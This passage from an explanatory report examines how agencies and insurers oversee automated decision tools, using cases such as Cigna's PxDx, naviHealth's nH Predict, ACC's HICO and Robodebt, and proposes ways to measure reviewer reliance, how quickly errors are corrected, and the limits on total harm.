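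Suppose the officers wrongly confirm six of the 50 honest claims. That is 12 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 5 to 24 percent. If it is 12 percent, the officers would confirm about 5,900 of the agency's 49,000 wrong flags. A harm estimate could then use 5,900 for the final decisions, but it would still need 49,000 for harm before the review, such as a stopped payment.

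*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's label. The agency can then count how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the label, and check whether the changes were for the better. Because this takes longer, the agency might do it for only one claim in twenty.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In March 2023 ProPublica published an investigation of PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna. PxDx compares a patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for it, and sends mismatches to a company doctor to deny. Internal records showed that doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors did not open patients' files.

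Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. Reviewing claims after treatment does limit the harm, but a patient could still have to pay the bill. Cigna had estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal.

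Patients sued, arguing among other things that their plans promised a decision by a medical director. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case go ahead, without deciding whether the reviews were adequate. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the signature on each denial is evidence of who was responsible for it, but not that anyone checked it.

### nH Predict and the cost of disagreeing

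Reviewers with plenty of time may still follow a prediction if they could be fired for departing from it. The UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth has a tool called nH Predict that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. The health news site STAT reported in November 2023 that managers had told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, and that employees who missed the target could be disciplined or fired.

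If that is accurate, the staff had almost no authority to disagree, however well they knew the patient. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organisational design before interface design, and this case illustrates why. A clearer screen or a better explanation of the prediction would not have helped staff with a 1 percent target.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide that helps staff, families and care providers plan, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

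Patients' families sued in November 2023 and alleged that the tool had a 90 percent error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. But they also alleged that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Those patients may well have had the strongest cases, so the 90 percent figure is weak evidence about denials for the other 99.8 percent. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let the families pursue those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The insurance documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so much of the case depends on whether they did.

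A US Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. The rise alone doesn't establish whether a tool influenced the reviewers, because the mix of requests or the company's policy may have changed.

### ACC's "suspend" label

The same question arises at ACC, New Zealand's public injury insurer. ACC has published less about its flagging tool than about the system that accepts claims automatically. Bradley, reporting for the broadcaster RNZ, obtained internal documents about the flagging tool, HICO ("Highly Influenceable Claims Outcomes"). It uses Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read medical notes, letters from health providers, scan results and transcripts of calls between claimants and case managers. According to the documents, it should identify "claims that can be suspended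 quickly by the clinical advisors".

ACC began a trial in October 2025. It covered people with bruises, sprains or strains who had received weekly compensation for 70 to 365 days, had been scanned in the past six months, and held a medical certificate saying they still couldn't work. ACC left out severe injuries and other complex or sensitive claims. The model labelled each claim "suspend", "client on track" or "cannot assess".

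A "suspend" label created a high-priority task for a case manager, who had 72 hours to review the claim and could refer it to a clinical advisor. To refer it, the case manager had to answer the question "why you think incapacity is not related to the covered injury". A case manager who believed the injury was still the cause would have had no reason to fill that in. The advisor had to answer a more neutral question, which was whether the clinical information supported a link between the symptoms and the injury.

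The first version of the model did badly. Bradley's report gives a figure of roughly 80 percent for claims flagged and later found to be false positives, but the wording is ambiguous and could mean that 80 percent of the flags were wrong. News Wire's *ACC is using an AI tool to find injured New Zealanders* (2026), an AI-written summary of the report, interprets the figure as the share of claims the model flagged, most of them wrongly. Either way, staff rejected many labels, so they could disagree with the model. ACC eventually chose a third version, which flagged about half of the claims it screened.

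When staff selected claims by hand, clinical advisors recommended suspension for about 15 percent of those reviewed. With HICO, they recommended it for 23.5 percent. ACC has used the tool routinely since June 2026 and now includes people who have received payments for as little as 50 days.

### What ACC says about its staff

ACC maintains that HICO neither decides nor recommends anything. "Any recommendation for suspension is an action taken by a case manager," Michael Dreyer, a deputy chief executive, told RNZ. A review can also lead to more rehabilitation or financial support. Michael Frampton, another deputy chief executive, had likewise told RNZ in November 2025 that ACC used AI to find clients who might need a further review to get the right support. That account fits less well with a label that read "suspend" and a trial meant to increase the share of claims ending in suspension.

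Frampton later said that HICO had flagged about 2,100 claims since the rollout and that half of the reviews had changed nothing (Walton, 2026, *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions*). In the other half, ACC had increased, modified or suspended the person's entitlements, but Frampton couldn't say how many reviews led to each outcome. The reviews that changed nothing are decent evidence that staff don't approve every flag. But without those numbers for the other half, nobody outside ACC can tell whether the tool mostly helps people or mostly ends their payments.

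Some coverage links the tool to a steep rise in suspension letters. ACC sent 17,310 in 2021 and 68,147 between January and October 2026. HICO can't explain much of the rise, because even if every changed claim since June had ended in suspension, that would be about 1,050 letters, or 1.5 percent of the 2026 total. The number of letters had also doubled in 2025, mostly before the trial began. Frampton attributes much of the increase to a newer practice of sending the letter when someone's medical certificate expires.

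Pressure on the reviewers is a more serious concern. RNZ (2025) reported that ACC's minister had strictly instructed it to reduce the number of long-term claims, and that ACC had a goal of 11,675 exits by June 2026. That goal applies to the whole organisation, and none of RNZ's reporting describes penalties for individual staff. An assessor should still ask whether case managers or advisors have their own targets, and whether anyone asks them to explain a low suspension rate.

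### Better targeting or undue influence

The rise from 15 to 23.5 percent has two possible explanations, and both could be true. HICO may be better than staff at finding people whose injury no longer keeps them from work, in which case the advisors are right to suspend more of the claims it selects. Or advisors may be more willing to suspend a claim because they know the software selected it.

ACC could separate them by showing some reviewers the flag and hiding it from others. It would randomly split about 700 claims that the model has labeled "suspend" into two groups. One group would go through the usual process. Reviewers would receive the other group as ordinary reviews, without the alert, the priority mark or the leading question, mixed in with claims that staff had picked by hand.

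| Explanation | Suspension recommended, flag shown | Suspension recommended, flag hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Better targeting only | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Influence only | 23.5% | 15% |
| Some of each | 23.5% | Somewhere between |

The "influence only" row is based on the assumption that the flagged claims are no weaker than the ones staff used to choose. ACC could test this with 350 claims in each group, which would give it about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as 15 versus 23.5 percent. It has already flagged three times as many claims as it would need for the test.

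Even if hiding the flag made no difference, the suspensions could still be wrong. The model and the advisor read the same file, so a diagnosis missing from it will mislead them both. Warren Forster, a lawyer who represents claimants, told RNZ that a sprain can hide an undiagnosed injury. Most of his recently suspended clients got the decision overturned with medical evidence, though people who hire a lawyer probably have stronger cases than average.

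ACC requires staff who suspend an entitlement to use independent expert evidence that clearly shows the injury is no longer the cause. The evidence should preferably come from the person's own health provider or a clinician who has assessed them. This rule is a strong safeguard if staff follow it. An assessor could sample 100 suspensions that began with a HICO flag and count how many files contain such evidence from someone who had examined the person. Doctors from outside ACC could then judge the same cases without knowing the outcome.

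### The Universal Credit test

DWP, the British benefits department, is well placed to run this kind of comparison before it expands a new tool. It is testing a model that picks existing Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether a claim is accurate, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). DWP says that staff will make all the decisions. In December 2024, a minister told Parliament that the department did not use algorithmic risk scoring to select these reviews, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024).

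A review affects claimants whatever staff decide. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 people who had been through a review, and expect the scheme to reach millions of claimants in the coming years. At that scale, many honest people would have to prove their circumstances even if staff decided every case correctly.

Human review helped DWP find a problem with its Advances model. Staff don't see the model's risk rating, so their verdicts are a fairly independent check on it. Civil Service World reports that those verdicts showed the model was more likely to refer people aged 35 and over, even though its referrals of them were less likely to be correct, so DWP decided to retrain it. If staff had seen the scores and trusted them, they might have rejected more of the older applicants, which would have made the model look accurate.

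Staff rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, but DWP hasn't published how many flagged requests they approved, so the override rate can't be calculated. For the new test, DWP should publish both numbers, along with the results for a random sample of claims that staff review in the same queue without knowing which claims the model flagged. If they find errors in 30 percent of the flagged claims and 10 percent of the random ones, the model is targeting well.

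### Experiments in which people followed wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The EU AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of this tendency, but awareness may not be enough. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Because the scores also cover the three cases with sound advice, the planted errors probably lowered scores on the other three by more than that.

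Bias can pass from a tool to its reviewers in the same way. Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates with and without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favored one racial group, participants favored it too, in up to 90 percent of cases. The participants were volunteers in an online study and faced no consequences for their choices, so professional recruiters might do better.

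Looking for more information doesn't necessarily help reviewers either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of people judging answers from an AI that they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". In one study, participants became more confident in the AI's answers after searching online, even when the answers were wrong. In the other, reading arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. Dana's officer might search a file for signs of fraud and find some, because irregular earnings look suspicious to someone who already suspects fraud.

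### Experiments in which review helped

Child-protection workers did much better in a field experiment described in *Better Together?* (2025). They decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, with an algorithm's risk score in some cases and without it in others. The researchers then measured how much harm came to the children whose cases the workers chose not to investigate.

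Among such children with a high-risk score of 20, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers had not seen the score. When workers had seen it, harm was only 0.1 standard deviations above the average for the group without the tool. Workers who saw the score were evidently better at telling which high-scoring children they could safely leave alone. Following the score slightly more often would have brought no significant benefit, so workers were mostly right when they disagreed with it.

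The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which software first scored the scan. One radiologist read most of the scored scans, with the software's marks available, and two read those with the highest scores. Radiologists with the software found 338 cancers, compared with 262 under standard screening, with 44 percent fewer readings and almost the same rate of false positives. Final results in The Lancet in January 2026 showed that cancers discovered between screenings were no more common with the software (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76).

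The radiologists could look at the scans and had years of practice reading them without software. The child-protection workers could weigh the details of a report as well as its score. Many of the people in the less successful experiments had no comparable evidence, or received advice that researchers had deliberately made wrong. These differences may explain the results, but no single experiment varied all of them. Dana's officer is more like the radiologists if the agency provides the original payslips and enough time to read them, and more like the online volunteers if it provides only a score.

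### When reviewers fail the test

If officers miss too many planted errors, adding a second reviewer could help. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a question about second reviewers in its compliance checklist. If each officer misses 20 percent of the wrong labels and their mistakes are independent, only 4 percent will get past both. But close to 20 percent could still get past both if the same label or incomplete file misleads them. The second officer should therefore not see the label or the first officer's verdict.

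Raising the threshold is often cheaper. At the higher threshold in the earlier example, Dana's agency would flag 23,800 claims instead of 67,000, and its five officers would have 20 minutes per claim instead of seven. The classifier would miss 4,000 more ineligible claims, but rushed officers would probably have missed some of those anyway.

Neither remedy helps with cases that never reach an officer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, however competent they are. If the agency sends officers only the classifier's low-confidence labels, they will never see its high-confidence mistakes. The agency should therefore plant some errors at the start of the pipeline, as complete dummy claims, and count how many reach an officer.

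## Measuring how quickly errors are corrected

Officers will wrongly confirm some labels, and other labels take effect before any officer sees them. The harm from these errors depends largely on how long they last, so an assessor has to measure two things. The first is how long a person such as Dana waits for the agency to completely undo a wrong label. The second is how long the agency takes to notice that its classifier is failing many people and to stop the failures. Both are needed because an agency can settle every complaint within a week and still repeat the same mistake for years.

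The total loss depends on the two times multiplied together. Suppose a faulty update makes Dana's agency stop 200 honest people's payments each week, and each person waits three weeks for a correction. If the agency finds the fault after ten weeks, 2,000 people will have lost a total of 6,000 weeks of income. If it takes two years, 20,800 people will have lost 62,400 weeks, even though each person still waited three weeks.

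### What the individual clock should include

Time to correction lasts until the label's final effect on the person ends, but official figures often cover only the middle of that period. Dana's case might go like this:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software labels the claim "review" and stops the payment |
| 6 | The agency's letter arrives |
| 20 | Dana finds the payslips and complains |
| 34 | An officer clears the claim |
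| 41 | The missing money reaches Dana's account |
| 120 | The housing office removes Dana from its list of suspected fraudsters |

The agency could truthfully report that it resolved the complaint in 14 days, but Dana went without the money for 41 days and was on the housing office's list for most of four months.

Australian tribunal figures have the same limit. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) gives a median of 16 weeks to resolve cases about Services Australia, the agency that pays the country's benefits. This period starts when someone lodges a case, so it excludes the time they spent waiting for the original decision and preparing to challenge it.

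The median correction time can also look short because it leaves out errors that are still uncorrected, which may be the worst cases. Suppose the agency wrongly stops 100 payments on one day, corrects 60 within a week and has not corrected the other 40 after three months. The median covers only the 60 corrected cases, so it is a week or less. The agency should report the share of all known errors that it corrected within 7, 30 and 90 days. In this example, all three figures would be 60 percent.

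### Suspended from Instagram and Facebook

In 2025, many people complained that Meta had wrongly suspended their accounts, often for supposedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC that summer, and tens of thousands of people signed a petition about wrongful bans. Users described losing years of photographs and, in some cases, the accounts that brought customers to their businesses. Some feared that the police would get involved, as they had with the father in San Francisco.

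Users could appeal, but many complained that the appeals process didn't work. When BBC journalists raised individual cases with Meta's press office, the company often restored the account, sometimes within hours. One man in Scotland had been locked out for about a month by then. Such quick reversals suggest that Meta already had the evidence it needed and that nobody had looked at it properly. Bank of America likewise unfroze accounts early only for people whose complaints reached its executives.

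These reports are not enough to work out how many accounts Meta wrongly suspended or what share of appeals succeeded. Some of the 500 people may have broken the rules, and many innocent users would never think to write to a broadcaster. Journalists also tend to pursue the most convincing cases, so the success rate in those cases would not apply to everyone. Meta acknowledged a technical error that had suspended some Facebook groups, but denied a wider problem.

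In January 2026 the Oversight Board announced its first case about permanent account bans. The user in that case had posted threats, so it is a poor test of how Meta treats people it has wrongly accused. An assessor would need to know how long each restored account was suspended and how the complaint reached Meta. If accounts are restored within hours through the press office but take weeks through the appeal form, the delay arises in the appeal form route.

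### Why appeal counts mislead

Suppose Dana's agency stops 10,000 payments in a year, receives 200 appeals, and reverses 120 of the decisions. Even if it judges every appeal correctly, we know only that at least 120 decisions were wrong and at least 80 were right. The other 9,800 could all be right or all be wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 1.2 to 99.2 percent.

The agency can narrow this range by having independent officers review a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed. If they find 40 errors in 200 decisions, about 1,960 of the 9,800 decisions are probably wrong, with a plausible range of roughly 1,500 to 2,600. The appeals would then have revealed only about one error in seventeen.

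People who don't appeal may think the decision was right, but they may also not know that they can appeal, be unable to prove their case, or have given up. The agency can find out why by phoning some of them and asking whether the letter arrived, whether they thought the decision was wrong and what they did next. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that people may lack the resources, capacity or knowledge to seek a review. The Australian tribunal already hears social security cases for free, so cutting fees there would not solve this.

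Even when compensation is offered, only some of the people entitled to it claim it. In the latest settlement over Robodebt, Australia's unlawful debt-collection scheme, about 34 percent of the people covered by the lawsuit registered for a share. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026), the federal judge who approved the settlement, declined to treat this rate as a sign of either support or dissatisfaction. The case was well publicized, but many of those affected plausibly struggle with bureaucracy. An agency should be equally cautious about treating a low appeal rate as evidence that its decisions are good.

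### South Africa's online-only grant

South Africa launched the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It pays R370 a month, about $23, which is little more than half the country's food poverty line. Software checks government databases and applicants' bank accounts. Regulations from April 2022 allowed only online applications and often treated the software's result as final.

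According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, any bank deposit could count as income, so someone who had borrowed money or received it on behalf of a relative could look too well off for the grant. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, while the government estimated the target group at about 18.3 million. The fall does not measure the number of errors, because some of those who lost the grant may not have qualified under the new rules.

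Appeals were also online-only, so people who couldn't apply because they had no phone or data couldn't appeal either, and would be missing from both sets of figures. An agency in this position needs to look for errors among people who have never contacted it.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in July 2023. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of them unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorized the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 25 August 2026. That was more than four years after the rules took effect, a very long time to wait for a system-wide correction to a grant meant to relieve immediate distress.

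### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 and is the clearest case of officials letting a faulty system keep running. The software divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported for each fortnight on benefits. As with Michigan's MiDAS system, this averaging could make truthful reports of no income look false.

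The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. The government asked people to explain the discrepancy, which could date back to the 2010–11 tax year, and raised a debt if they couldn't, without having to show that they had been overpaid. A person who no longer had five-year-old payslips might have no way to answer. The government then deducted money from benefits, seized tax refunds and took money from bank accounts.

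According to Beach, the government demanded at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Other counts of the people affected exceed 526,000, probably because they include people whose debts did not depend on averaging.

### Five years of warnings

The government had evidence against averaging before it launched the scheme. The table lists the main warnings, drawn from the judgment and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved.

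| Date | Warning or finding | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Sent Cabinet a proposal that did not mention averaging |
| End of 2016 | Critics said publicly that the debts were inaccurate and possibly unlawful | Paused the scheme in January 2017 to improve how it ran |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that a debt based on averaging was unlawful | Neither appealed nor changed the method |
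| April 2017 | The Ombudsman, misled by an official, found the scheme consistent with the law | Resumed it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that parts of the method were unlawful | Stopped using averaging alone in November |

Carney's ruling was one of many. In the Department of Social Services' parliamentary transcript *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the minister Bill Shorten cited the Royal Commission's count of 424 cases in which the tribunal had rejected averaging. That is about one for every 1,000 people with an unlawful debt. An official who looked only at this rate would have seen that almost nobody had successfully challenged the scheme, but would have missed the legal objection that recurred in the rulings.

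Few people outside the government could read the tribunal's first-level decisions, because the tribunal did not publish them. The Canberra Times reports the Royal Commission's finding that an appeal to the next level would have made them public. By not appealing, the government avoided that publicity. Its two departments also had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions or passing important ones to senior staff. In *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*, Osborne writes that even suicides may have led only to reviews of the individual cases, not the whole scheme.

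The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017. According to figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), the government carried out about 220,000 reviews before then and about 929,000 afterward, so roughly 81 percent came after the problems were apparent. Not every review produced a debt, but stopping in early 2017 would have spared most of the people who eventually received a letter.

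The dates are hard to reconcile with former ministers' claim that the government stopped the program once it learned of the problems, although the Ombudsman's finding would have reassured anyone who didn't know how officials had obtained it. An assessor should therefore ask what evidence an outside reviewer saw before relying on the reviewer's approval. By comparison, Britain's tax authority took two to four weeks to act once the problems with its Child Benefit checks became clear.

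### Settlements and accountability

The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The scheme has cost it more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The government refunded the money it had taken and cancelled the remaining debts, and a first settlement in 2021 added about A$112 million.

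The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers did not have in 2021. Two claimants used them to reopen the case, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent. In June 2026 Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation. After the litigation funder receives A$35 million, about A$3,500 remains for each of the roughly 125,000 people who registered.

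People the government took money from can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 or, if they want more, have their losses assessed individually. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated in October 2026, Services Australia expects fixed payments to be made by March 2027 and individual ones to start in mid-2028. Someone wrongly accused in 2015 could therefore wait thirteen years for full compensation. Some parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal have also waited years.

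The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why an earlier legal objection had disappeared from the proposal. The anti-corruption investigation cleared Morrison and three others of corrupt conduct. It found serious corrupt conduct by two officials, Mark Withnell, who misled another department in 2015, and Serena Wilson, who misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that prosecution is unlikely because courts can't use admissions the commission compelled. A separate inquiry found that 12 public servants had breached their code of conduct a total of 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*.

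The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Services Australia generally stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, and that Services Australia and the Department of Social Services bring important tribunal rulings to senior officials. The government accepted every recommendation, at least in principle. But when the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four agencies in 2024, including Services Australia, none had a public strategy for learning from tribunal decisions. That October, the Department of Social Services announced that it would recalculate another group of debts using its own reading of the law, which a recent tribunal decision had cast doubt on. A department that disagrees with a tribunal should appeal so that a court can settle the question.

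### What repayment can't undo

Repayment with interest nearly undoes the harm of a missed payment if the person has savings. Without savings, a missed payment can lead to eviction, and the money may arrive after another family has moved into the home. Illness caused by months of stress or hunger may also continue after the money is repaid.

Harm can rise suddenly when a deadline passes. Ten people who each wait one week for a correction may suffer no lasting loss, while one person who waits ten weeks may lose a home, even though the total wait is the same. An assessor should find the earliest serious deadline, such as the date when a landlord can start eviction proceedings, and measure what share of errors the agency corrects before it.

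Correcting an error cannot undo a death. Rhys Cauzzo died by suicide in January 2017, about ten weeks after debt collectors began pursuing him for A$17,000. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government later reduced the debt to zero. Under the new settlement, people who were close to someone who died can claim for their own psychiatric illness if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

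Detailed accounts of particular people, including testimony from two mothers, provide strong evidence that Robodebt contributed to some suicides. The Royal Commission knew of at least three such deaths and was confident there were others, according to the BBC's *Robodebt*.

The evidence for a much larger number is weak. Many social media posts have blamed the scheme for 2,030 deaths, but McCutchan, in *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths*, traces that figure to a count of everyone who died, from any cause, after receiving a letter about their income between July 2016 and October 2018. The deaths amount to about 0.2 percent of the 925,000 letters the department sent, and ordinary mortality could largely explain them. Jane Pirkis, who directs a mental health research center, told McCutchan that 2,030 would be almost a third of all suicides in Australia over the period,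 which is unlikely.

Pirkis knew of no statistical study of suicides caused by the scheme. The government sent the letters over several years, so researchers could compare hospital admissions, evictions and deaths among people who received one early with those among similar people whose letters came later. Until someone does this, the total is unknown, but an agency doesn't need it to know that it should correct errors before rent is due.

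### Submitting known errors

The most direct way to measure how quickly errors are corrected is to create some and time their correction. The assessor sets up dummy claimants who are plainly eligible, has the system flag them, and asks testers to get the flags removed. The testers should use only the channels open to ordinary claimants, and the staff who handle the complaints should not know which cases are tests.

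The cases should include people who will find it hard to complain. Some testers might have every document and a good internet connection, while others have lost their payslips, moved house or can only telephone in the evening. Results for Dana's agency might look like this:

| How the tester complained | Test cases | Fully corrected within 30 days | Still wrong after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, with payslips | 20 | 18 | 0 |
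| By telephone, with payslips | 20 | 11 | 4 |
| By letter, without payslips | 20 | 3 | 13 |

If most real complaints arrive online, the agency's statistics will resemble the first row. The people in the last row are the most likely to give up, so they would barely appear in those statistics.

A case counts as corrected only when the agency has restored the payment, cancelled any debt and corrected every copy of the label it sent elsewhere. The test should continue until then, even if an officer closes the complaint on the second day. Sixty cases are enough to expose a bad process, but even if the agency corrected all 60 within 30 days, it could still miss that deadline in up to about 5 percent of similar cases.

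The assessor can test the system clock in the same way, using twenty more dummy claims that share one fault, such as monthly payslips that the software reads as weekly ones. The testers would complain to different offices over several weeks. The assessor should record when somebody first reports a common cause, when the report reaches a manager who can pause the classifier, and how long the agency then takes to find the other people affected by the same fault, including those who never complained.

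## Setting a limit on total harm and enforcing it

By this stage an assessor should know how many people a label affects, how long a fault could last and how much harm one wrong label can do to a person. Multiplying these numbers gives the harm bound. Making sure that somebody enforces each number as a limit takes more work, but it is needed because a software fault could push the numbers above their usual levels.

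### The calculation

harm bound = people acted on per week × weeks until the system stops × share wrongly labeled × worst harm to each person

Suppose the software at Dana's agency can stop at most 50 payments a week, and the agency's checks would expose a serious fault within four weeks. Then at most 200 people can lose a payment before somebody switches the software off. If each could lose at most £800, the bound is 50 × 4 × 100% × £800, or £160,000.

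With the share set at 100 percent, the bound holds even if every label is wrong, so the assessor doesn't have to rely on accuracy figures. For an ordinary month, the agency can use a measured share instead. If 30 percent of its stops are usually wrong, it should expect to harm about 60 people.

The share can't exceed 100 percent, but the other three factors have a useful ceiling only if the agency creates one.

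| Factor | What limits it | What can happen without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| People acted on per week | A cap in the software | A bad update reaches every claimant overnight |
| Weeks until the system stops | A stop rule, and someone with the authority to apply it | The fault lasts until a court or a newspaper intervenes |
| Worst harm to each person | Limits on what the label triggers and who else receives it | A missed payment leads to an eviction or a lost job |

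The £800 limit holds only if the agency restores every payment within a set time, whether or not the claimant complains. It also depends on the label staying inside the agency. If a housing office acts on the label too, the agency can no longer say how much harm each person could suffer at worst.

Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022) point out in *De-Risking Automated Decisions* that human offices already have a cap of sorts, because each employee can handle only so many cases. An agency that automates loses that limit, so it has to set one deliberately.

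The calculation can also leave out people the system never labeled. Hoffmann reports that after Chicago police adopted ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, officers went out on about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. They took longer to reach people who had called 911 and were less likely to arrest the perpetrator. Those callers wouldn't appear in any count of false alarms, so the assessor should add a line for people who wait longer because staff are busy responding to flags.

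### How far the first Child Benefit rollout could have gone

In HMRC's first Child Benefit rollout, staff suspended families' payments based on travel records. The main limit on the number of families affected seems to have been the length of the list of matches from the Home Office. According to the National Audit Office, the Home Office supplied 40,537 matches, and HMRC removed 2,077 before opening any inquiries. That left about 38,500 claimants, and HMRC had reached 23,794 of them when it stopped.

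In each of the first seven weeks, HMRC opened between 219 and 431 inquiries. The weekly number then rose from 268 in early September to 5,240 six weeks later. HMRC recognized the problem around mid-October, about 11 weeks after the start, and stopped at the end of the month. At a steady 300 a week, it would have opened about 4,200 inquiries over those 14 weeks. With a cap of 50 a week, it would have opened no more than 700.

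If the pace had been slower, HMRC might have taken longer to notice the problem, because fewer families would have telephoned and the press might have ignored them. But at 50 claimants a week, HMRC could have taken 80 weeks to notice and the problem would still have affected only 4,000 claimants.

### Expected harm, worst case and tail risk

The harm bound describes the worst case under stated assumptions. Expected harm is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. Tail risk is the risk of rare but very large losses. An assessor can measure it as, for example, the average harm in the worst 1 percent of years.

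Suppose Dana's agency must choose between two systems. System A wrongly stops 20 payments every week, each for one week. System B wrongly stops only five a week, but has a 1 percent chance each year of a fault that stops 50,000 people's payments for a week. The table shows how many weeks of income honest claimants would lose under each system.

| | System A | System B | System B with a cap of 500 stops a week |
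|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 1,040 | 260 | 260 |
| Year with the fault | Does not occur | 50,260 | About 755 |
| Expected harm per year | 1,040 | 760 | About 265 |
| Average of the worst 1 percent of years | 1,040 | 50,260 | About 755 |

Without the cap, B has the lower expected harm if the 1 percent figure is right, but A does if the true probability is above about 1.6 percent. At 5 percent, B's expected harm is 2,760 weeks. With the cap, B is the better choice at any of these probabilities, so the agency doesn't have to agree on a number that nobody can measure.

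Expected harm is a good guide for small, frequent and reversible errors, such as those that depend on where the agency sets its threshold. The agency will make these errors thousands of times, so the actual harm will be close to the expected harm. Tail risk matters more when one fault can hit many people at once and there is decent evidence of how often such faults occur. If nobody can estimate the probability, or if the harm would be irreversible or too large for the agency to repair, the agency should base the limit on the worst case.

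Caetano and colleagues use "high risk" to mean a high expected loss. That definition is reasonable for ranking ordinary risks, but they warn that methods for quantifying AI risk are immature and that organisations have incentives to underestimate it. Both problems are most serious for rare events, where a small change in a guess can reverse the decision, as it does for System B.

### What a clean record proves

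An agency may argue that a disaster is unlikely because its system has never had one. There is a simple way to work out how much that record is worth. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and the approximation works when *p* is small.

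| Cases without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 1,000,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

For faults that affect everyone at once, each year provides only one observation. Ten years without such a fault would rule out only annual risks above about 26 percent. To support the 1 percent annual risk claimed for System B, the agency would need about 300 years without one.

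The rule assumes that cases are independent, so it fails when errors are correlated. Suppose the agency runs 3,000 test claims in 30 nightly batches of 100, and none fails. The rule gives an upper limit of 0.1 percent. But if a typical fault ruins a whole batch, the agency has effectively run only 30 independent tests, and the upper limit is about 10 percent.

Most errors are only partly correlated. A rough correction is to divide the number of test cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the batch size and *r* is the correlation within a batch, from 0 to 1. With batches of 100 and a correlation of 0.05, the 3,000 tests count as about 500 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to 0.6 percent. No correction helps if the agency changes the system after testing, because the error-free results came from the old version.

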